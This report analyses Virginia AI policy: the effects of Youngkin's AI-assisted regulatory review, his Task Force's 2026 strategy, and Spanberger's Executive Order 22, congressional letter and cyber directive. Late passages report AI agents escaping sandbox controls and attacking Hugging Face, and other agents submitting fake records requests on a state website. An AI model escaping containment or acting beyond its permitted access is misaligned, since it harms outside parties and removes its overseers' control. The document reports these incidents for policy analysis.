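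A requirement can count as streamlined even if it remains in the regulation. The Board for Barbers and Cosmetology cut the training required for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000. Because this was a one-third reduction, ORM multiplied the number of requirements associated with the training by 0.33. If there were 30, the board would get credit for streamlining about ten, even if all 30 remained.

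The Department of Housing and Community Development used a similar method on a far larger scale. It considered 98.5% of its 161,262 requirements critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it couldn't just delete a quarter of them. Instead it calculated that changes to the building code had saved $24,102 on the construction of a typical house, divided this by $93,870, an estimate of how much regulation adds to the cost of a new home, and claimed a 25.7% reduction. If applied to all of the department's requirements, that percentage would account for about 41,000 of the 48,237 that ORM counted as streamlined there. This seems a poor measure, because the requirements also include fire regulations, and savings on a house are weak evidence of how much those were reduced.

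The Department of Transportation streamlined another 43,773 requirements. Together the two departments account for 92,010, or 77% of the state's total. Agencies across the state also removed more than 57,000 requirements by dropping outside documents that their regulations had made binding. They had already stopped enforcing many of those documents.

The best way to separate the AI's contribution from the rest is to compare the totals when Youngkin signed EO 51 with those at the end of his term.

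| Measure | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements streamlined | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Words cut from guidance documents | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Claimed savings per year | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

A spokesman for Youngkin said AI played no role in reaching the 25% goal, according to Royal Examiner's *Youngkin Turns to AI to Cut More Red Tape Across Virginia Government*. AI could therefore have influenced at most about 30,000 requirements and 430,000 words, and probably far fewer. On July 8, before EO 51, Youngkin had already said the state was on track for a 33% reduction, according to Reason.

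The Department of Transportation may also account for most of the later increase. VPM News reported that one change to the department's highway access rules accounted for 21,684 of the 89,000 requirements streamlined by July. If the department had streamlined few other requirements by then, it streamlined about 22,000 more by January. ORM's report does not show whether the AI suggested any of them.

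AI contributed even less to the cuts in guidance. ORM wrote that the 49.7% cut came "almost exclusively" from eliminating whole documents, whereas the AI mostly suggested shortening them. Eleven agencies removed all their guidance from Town Hall, usually because the material did not meet the legal definition of guidance, according to the newsletter *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025). Removing such material from a website doesn't necessarily relieve anyone of a duty. One of the eleven agencies, the Department of Human Resource Management, cut its guidance from 1.5 million words to none.

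The savings are also hard to credit to AI. Agencies calculated their own savings, and Reason reported that the governor's office attributed $700 million of the original $1.2 billion to the housing changes.

### Is this a good use of AI?

The main argument for the pilot is that governments rarely review their old rules. Bull wrote that AI can do in hours what might take a person months or years, and that checking its work is much faster than doing the research from scratch. The contract was cheap by government standards. Finding fees that an agency has no authority to charge would also be useful to people on either side of the debate over how much regulation the state needs.

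Accuracy is the most serious concern. Bull told the conference that AI tools sometimes struggle with formal legal text and imprecise words such as "may", according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center. His answer was human review, which is reasonable if staff have enough time and legal knowledge. But many agencies did not have time to finish their guidance documents, and Bull told VPM News that AI would let the state manage with "much smaller" teams.

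Some errors also matter more than others. Reporting a contradiction that isn't there wastes a lawyer's time, but if the software labels a requirement discretionary when federal law demands it, an agency could repeal something it has to keep. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, told VPM News that governments should test several models and keep monitoring their performance as the stakes rise. ORM could have started by having lawyers check a random sample of the tool's classifications, then publishing the error rate. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) goes further and opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking.

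Even perfect legal analysis would not settle which rules are worth keeping. At the same conference, Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, doubted that comparing states could show whether stricter or looser regulation was better. Bull replied that if a state with looser rules had no complaints or evidence of harm, stricter states should review their own. The lack of complaints or evidence is a good reason to review a rule but a weaker reason to cut it, because the other state may not have looked for harm. Philip Agee, a construction professor at Virginia Tech, told VPM News that people tend to change building rules without later studying the results.

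Coglianese also warned that a large percentage cut can exaggerate the benefits, since the deleted pages may be ones "nobody reads anymore". Bull's tool could in principle have helped with this by ranking rules by cost, but the state still based its official targets on the number of requirements and words.

Vulcan's claims should be treated with some caution. Jones told Reason that the tool was neutral, "an administrative lawyer in a box", but he also told VPM News that he and his colleagues started the company with the idea that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state". A company with that goal could still build accurate software, but the goal is a reason for the customer to test it. Vulcan's launch post on its investor Y Combinator's website was titled "Virginia Required Our Product by Law". EO 51 was an executive order, not a statute, and press accounts describe a duty to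 use AI rather than Vulcan's product.

### Permit pilots and other states

Two other agencies, the Department of Environmental Quality and the Department of Education, launched pilots that used AI for a narrower task, checking whether permit or license applications were complete and pointing out deficiencies. ORM hoped this would save thousands of hours by directing staff to the applications that needed more attention, but it reported no results for either pilot. The environment department may have had more trouble using AI this way, because applicants could complete the whole process online for only 43% of its approvals, compared with 100% at the education department.

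ORM also wrote that other states were "now following suit" with AI reviews of their regulations, but did not name them. It listed Texas, Indiana, Alaska and South Carolina as having adopted some version of Virginia's wider approach to regulation, which does not necessarily include AI.

Texas did hire Vulcan, but for a different purpose. The Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office's *Meet SAM and Efficiency.Texas.Gov* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers the public's questions about state laws and regulations in English and Spanish. That chatbot is closer to the permit chatbot that ORM ran out of time to try.

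South Carolina came closer to copying the review, though a political action committee, South Carolina DOGE, proposed the plan, not the state. The group wanted a tool to compare regulations with statutes, flag mismatches and rewrite the rules in plain English. Route Fifty reported that it was talking to Vulcan and other vendors and had hired Matt Nolan, Youngkin's former deputy director of deregulatory efforts. VPM News also mentioned efforts in Ohio and San Francisco.

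## The Task Force's final report and the change of governor (2026)

On January 14, 2026, three days before Youngkin left office, his administration published the Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026). The nineteen-page report covers education, workforce development, energy, law and the state's own use of AI. Much of it describes work the administration had already done. VITA's short notice, *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026), describes the report as focusing on "initiatives and accomplishments".

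The introduction describes the members as bipartisan, but also as sharing Youngkin's vision for AI in Virginia. The report contains no dissenting views, does not estimate the cost of any recommendation and sets only one deadline, 2030. In a cover letter, ORM's director, Reeve Bull, wrote that the group included law enforcement experts. The member list identifies one person with police experience, Bill Cleveland, a former Capitol Police officer.

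### Education and the workforce

The education chapter has the longest list of accomplishments. The state's association of school superintendents, working with the Department of Education, had helped 75 school systems plan for generative AI, with four in-person training sessions for each regional group. The department had published model policies on acceptable use, data privacy and internet safety. Fifteen "lab schools" run with colleges were giving pupils access to university expertise. In higher education, George Mason University had hosted a summit that led to a reference guide for colleges, and Hampton University had started a computer science degree with AI and machine learning. The University of Virginia's nursing school was using generative AI to simulate patients.

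The Task Force wrote that every such use of AI followed the Education Guidelines, but not how anyone had checked.

The report's main recommendation was that Virginia keep raising its academic standards, because, the members argued, students who can't read, do math or reason well will not be able to use AI properly. They also recommended short courses for teachers and students, including on how to recognize false information from generative AI. Three of the six education recommendations mostly describe things already under way. For example, the one on local control notes that the Department of Education "encourages" school divisions to write their own AI policies.

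The state had already built a website with Google that offered free courses in basic AI skills and in writing prompts. The Task Force's much bigger goal was for Virginia to have the most AI-ready workforce in the country by 2030, with at least basic training for every working-age Virginian. Most of this goal came from an existing plan by Virginia Works, the state's workforce agency, which Government Technology quoted in its coverage of the report.

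The Task Force proposed five measures of progress:

- training programs that include AI or digital skills
- people who receive digital training at the state's job centers
- employers who help design courses
- employers who receive incentives for training their staff, and the value of those incentives
- schools or districts that teach AI literacy

None of these would show whether the state was close to training everyone. Someone who took the Google course at home would not appear in the job center figures, and someone who took two courses might appear twice. Surveying working-age adults on whether they had received any AI training would better test the 2030 goal, though it wouldn't show whether the training helped them keep or find a job.

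The same chapter lists "screening large applicant pools" as an opportunity for AI to assist people and does not mention the risk of discrimination. Hiring was one of the main subjects of HB 2094, the bill on high-risk AI that Youngkin had vetoed ten months earlier.

### Energy

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and the Task Force expected AI to increase demand for electricity considerably if current trends continued. It said the size of the effect was unknown and gave no estimate. This chapter contains four sets of recommendations but no list of accomplishments.

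The report recommended that state agencies help utilities and the regional grid operator manage new large customers. It also recommended that agencies promote data center sites near power plants and transmission lines, including some in South and Southwest Virginia, where utilities have more capacity available. Some data centers could have generators "behind the meter", which supply power directly to the building instead of through the public grid. The report also recommended using AI to run the grid more efficiently and speeding up approvals for new power plants and lines.

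The siting advice is sensible because a data center next to spare capacity needs fewer new power lines. But it doesn't settle who pays when there is not enough power. The Task Force wanted the state to prioritize new generation so that residents would not face higher bills, but it didn't explain how residents would avoid paying for that generation.

### Six principles for AI law

The legal chapter gives legislators and regulators six principles:

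1. Policy should speed up innovation in Virginia instead of constraining it with new rules.
2. The market already gives companies and investors reasons to make AI safe and secure, though the state may need to add incentives.
3. Existing laws cover most harms, so any new law should fill a specific gap and be narrow. Children may need particular protection.
4. Government should regulate only when alternatives, such as private standards and university research, are "demonstrably insufficient".
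5. Regulation should help people make good decisions, for instance through disclosure, and not limit their options.
6. Agencies should use AI to review existing regulations and write better ones.

Much of this repeats Youngkin's veto message of March 2025, although the Task Force gave a longer list of existing laws, adding consumer protection, intellectual property and child protection. It also shared his worry that rules which merely inconvenience a large company can keep a small one out of the market. It cited Europe as evidence that early regulation drives away investment, but gave no figures.

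The principle on disclosure is harder to reconcile with the veto. The Task Force wrote that citizens "should be made aware of whether and how AI was used" in decisions that affect them. HB 2094 would have required companies using high-risk AI to disclose much of this. The members never mentioned the bill, so it isn't clear whether they thought its disclosure rules were sound but its other duties too heavy, or wanted companies to disclose voluntarily.

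Discrimination law already forbids a lender to reject a borrower because of her race, so under the Task Force's approach the state would not need to ban that again for lenders that use AI models. If no law requires the lender to tell her that a model rejected her application, a narrow law could fill that gap by requiring a notice and an explanation, without the risk management program and impact assessments in HB 2094. Such a law would be cheaper for small lenders, but it would leave the borrower to discover any discrimination herself. She probably could not do that from a single rejection, because the pattern would only show up across many applicants.

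Even the narrow law might fail the Task Force's own test. Legislators would first have to show that voluntary disclosure was not working, which is hard when the people affected don't know that a company used AI.

The report treats child safety as the clearest reason for new protections, and raises it in the introduction and the chapters on education and law. But the Task Force did not propose a specific law, and wrote only that Virginia was "actively exploring" ways to keep children safe.

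ORM's closing report, published two days later, described the recommendations as supporting Virginia's "light touch" on regulation. Its summary of them includes guardrails against "clear misuses" but omits the disclosure principle and the concern for children, so anyone who read only the summary would think the Task Force's position was closer to the veto message than it was.

### AI in state government

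The Task Force reported that more than 120 uses of AI were being "studied or applied" in state government, including website translation, cybersecurity, internal search, and faster processing of permits and claims. VITA's registry had listed roughly 182 uses the previous October, but VITA had approved 112 by November, so the Task Force may have counted only approved uses.

The members said that VITA's central system for registering and approving AI protected data and prevented misuse. They recommended updating the approval process to help agencies make "optimal use" of AI, but did not mention the gaps that JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, had found in the registry two months earlier.

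The report also requires a person to "carefully review any outputs" and decide how to use them. This is reasonable for a benefits claim, but it does not fit the automatic translation of state websites, one of the Task Force's own examples. When software translates a page as a Spanish speaker opens it, nobody reviews the text before she relies on it. The state could check a sample of translations or have people translate the most important pages, but the Task Force discussed neither.

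The report has one sentence on the police rules that had been overdue in 2025. The Task Force wrote that the state had issued "model guidelines" for law enforcement, and linked to a file whose name refers to AI standards from the public safety secretariat. The same document may have served as both the standards for state officers and the model for local departments.

### What happened to Youngkin's orders

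In its closing report, ORM advised the next administration to keep the Task Force, appoint new members from time to time and hold at least two meetings a year. It also recommended keeping ORM, continuing the AI review of regulations and looking for more work to automate. It said officials should constantly ask, "does a human need to perform this task, or is it better automated?"

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, took office on January 17. Her first executive orders focused on the cost of living, a clear break from Youngkin's priorities, according to Axios' *Spanberger's executive orders set early tone for Virginia* (2026).

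Neither of Youngkin's two main AI orders is still in force. VITA's website marks EO 30 as rescinded, and Spanberger ended EO 51 on July 1. EO 30 was the Task Force's legal basis, so its rescission ended the group's formal role. Bull may not have expected much more from the existing members, since his covering letter said the report came "at the conclusion of" the Task Force's work.

ORM was vulnerable for the same reason. Youngkin had created it by Executive Order 19, and a later governor could close it or change its job without asking the legislature. Spanberger's order on developing and reviewing regulations, which ended EO 51, covers what had been ORM's main work. A statute would have given the office more protection, and ORM had noted that ALEC, the association of conservative legislators, had adopted a model bill for other states that would create such an office by statute.

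VITA's rules for agencies outlasted EO 30, since their current version rests on state law instead.

### Executive Order 22 and the 2026 task force

Spanberger's first large initiative on AI came eight months into her term, when she signed Executive Order 22 on September 18 as part of a package on data centers (Heckt, 2026, *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals*). By then data centers had become a major political issue in Virginia. On June 30 she had signed a group of energy laws from the 2026 legislative session, partly to protect households from the cost of new infrastructure for data centers, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI* (2026). The order also followed a months-long budget fight over the industry's tax exemptions and more recent worries about AI safety, but it did not impose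 a moratorium on development (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*).

The order's data center rules cover openness with communities, the environment, energy costs, clean power and jobs, and some need the General Assembly's approval, according to Gatz (2026) in *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force*.

Virginia Governor Spanberger's *Executive Order 22* (2026) creates a "rapid-response" AI task force and an AI Policy Planning Unit to support it. Among her reasons for the order, Spanberger wrote that companies had put AI into devices and software in ways people could not avoid, and that developers had used personal data, including children's data and mental health information, without express permission. She also wrote that workers faced uncertainty because AI might replace them.

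Spanberger's remaining reasons concerned much larger dangers. AI companies had reported foreign actors trying to use their products to build biological weapons or spy on critical infrastructure, and models that "escaped the companies' control, broken laws, and caused damage to other businesses". She noted that people in the industry were asking for rules to slow development and make it safer. She wrote that states had to do more because the federal government had refused to act.

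She was probably thinking of an incident that the consultant Gleb Tsipursky described the next day. He wrote in *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority* (2026) that, during internal tests, OpenAI's systems had got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. He cited METR, an evaluation group, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

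Tsipursky wanted the 2026 task force to recommend "authority budgets" for AI agents, which are limits on what an agent may do without a person's approval. A budget would specify which data and tools the agent can use, which records it can change and whether it can contact anyone outside. This would suit agents better than the earlier Task Force's rule that a person must review every output, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces anything to review. A budget alone would not have stopped the attack he described, in which the agents broke out of limits the company had already set, because the company would also have needed a reliable way to enforce it.

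### How the two bodies differ

Youngkin's Task Force was supposed to advise on legislation, pilots and the state's own AI rules, and it spent much of its time on how Virginia could win business. The stated concerns of Spanberger's task force are job losses, data privacy and cybersecurity. Youngkin's had twelve outside volunteers who met three times in public, and a four-person regulatory office ran it. Spanberger's has its own policy unit, and she soon gave it work alongside a cabinet secretary, so it appears more involved in the daily work of government.

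Both groups were concerned with work and children but approached them differently. The Task Force treated automation mainly as a reason for people to learn new skills, while Spanberger's order treats it as a threat to their livelihoods. These views are compatible, since training may help an office worker whose tasks change but do little for one whose job disappears.

The Task Force and Spanberger disagree most deeply over whether companies will make AI safe without being forced to. The Task Force thought that customers and investors would reward safe products. That is plausible when a failure hurts the buyer, as when a bank's new software leaks the bank's own data, but much less convincing when it hurts someone else. Hugging Face was not the customer in the incident Tsipursky described, and people harmed by a biological weapon would not be customers either. Spanberger's examples mostly involve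 harm to people or companies other than the buyer, and they are the stronger part of her case for regulation.

The change of party doesn't explain all of this. Some of the incidents behind Executive Order 22 happened after the Task Force finished its report, and a Republican governor might also have wanted to respond to them. Still, the January report has nothing on models escaping control or on AI-assisted weapons, even as possibilities.

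Spanberger's order has the same legal limits as Youngkin's, so she cannot order an AI company in California to slow down.

### The letter to Congress

Spanberger acknowledged this limit within days. In a September letter she asked Congress for a national AI framework, because "there are simply elements that have to happen on a national level", according to Newsroom America's *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026). She told WTOP that the federal government regulated defense, space and airlines, and called its failure to work on an AI framework "absolute negligence".

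The letter went to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers. Spanberger argued that self-regulation was inadequate, especially when chief executives were warning about "uncoordinated regulation", according to All Virginia News' *Governor Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026). That warning supports a federal law, but it fits awkwardly with her promise to keep acting at the state level, because companies could face many conflicting sets of rules if every state did the same. A federal minimum standard would reduce that problem only if states did not add very different requirements.

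### Executive Directive 6

Anthropic disclosed that, by October, some of its AI agents had taken unintended actions on government websites around the country. Spanberger said these included submitting fake public records requests through a Virginia Department of Education site. Her understanding was that the agents had not accessed sensitive information.

EO 30's approval rules required the Department of Education to register and assess AI that it chose to use. They were not designed for these agents, which belonged to a company that had not asked the department for anything. Protection against such agents depends more on ordinary website security, such as checking who is submitting a form and limiting how many requests one user can make.

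On October 23 Spanberger signed Executive Directive 6. According to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026), it orders the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security, Stanley Meador, to write a statewide plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks and making critical infrastructure more resilient. It also sets up a Cyber Consortium to coordinate state agencies, emergency managers, universities and private companies. Potomac Local News' *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) reported that the directive also requires an independent review of weaknesses in the state's data systems.

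The governor's office also saw urgency because AI had made it faster and cheaper to find and exploit software flaws. That week, researchers had discovered critical flaws, about a decade old, in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A state with many old systems is at particular risk because an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw.

Under the directive, the 2026 task force and Meador must also hold regular briefings with leading AI companies, researchers and regulators to identify new threats and work out responses. The companies can decide whether to attend and how much to disclose. Virginia will also consult its public universities and other states about their readiness for AI cyberattacks and about the risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.
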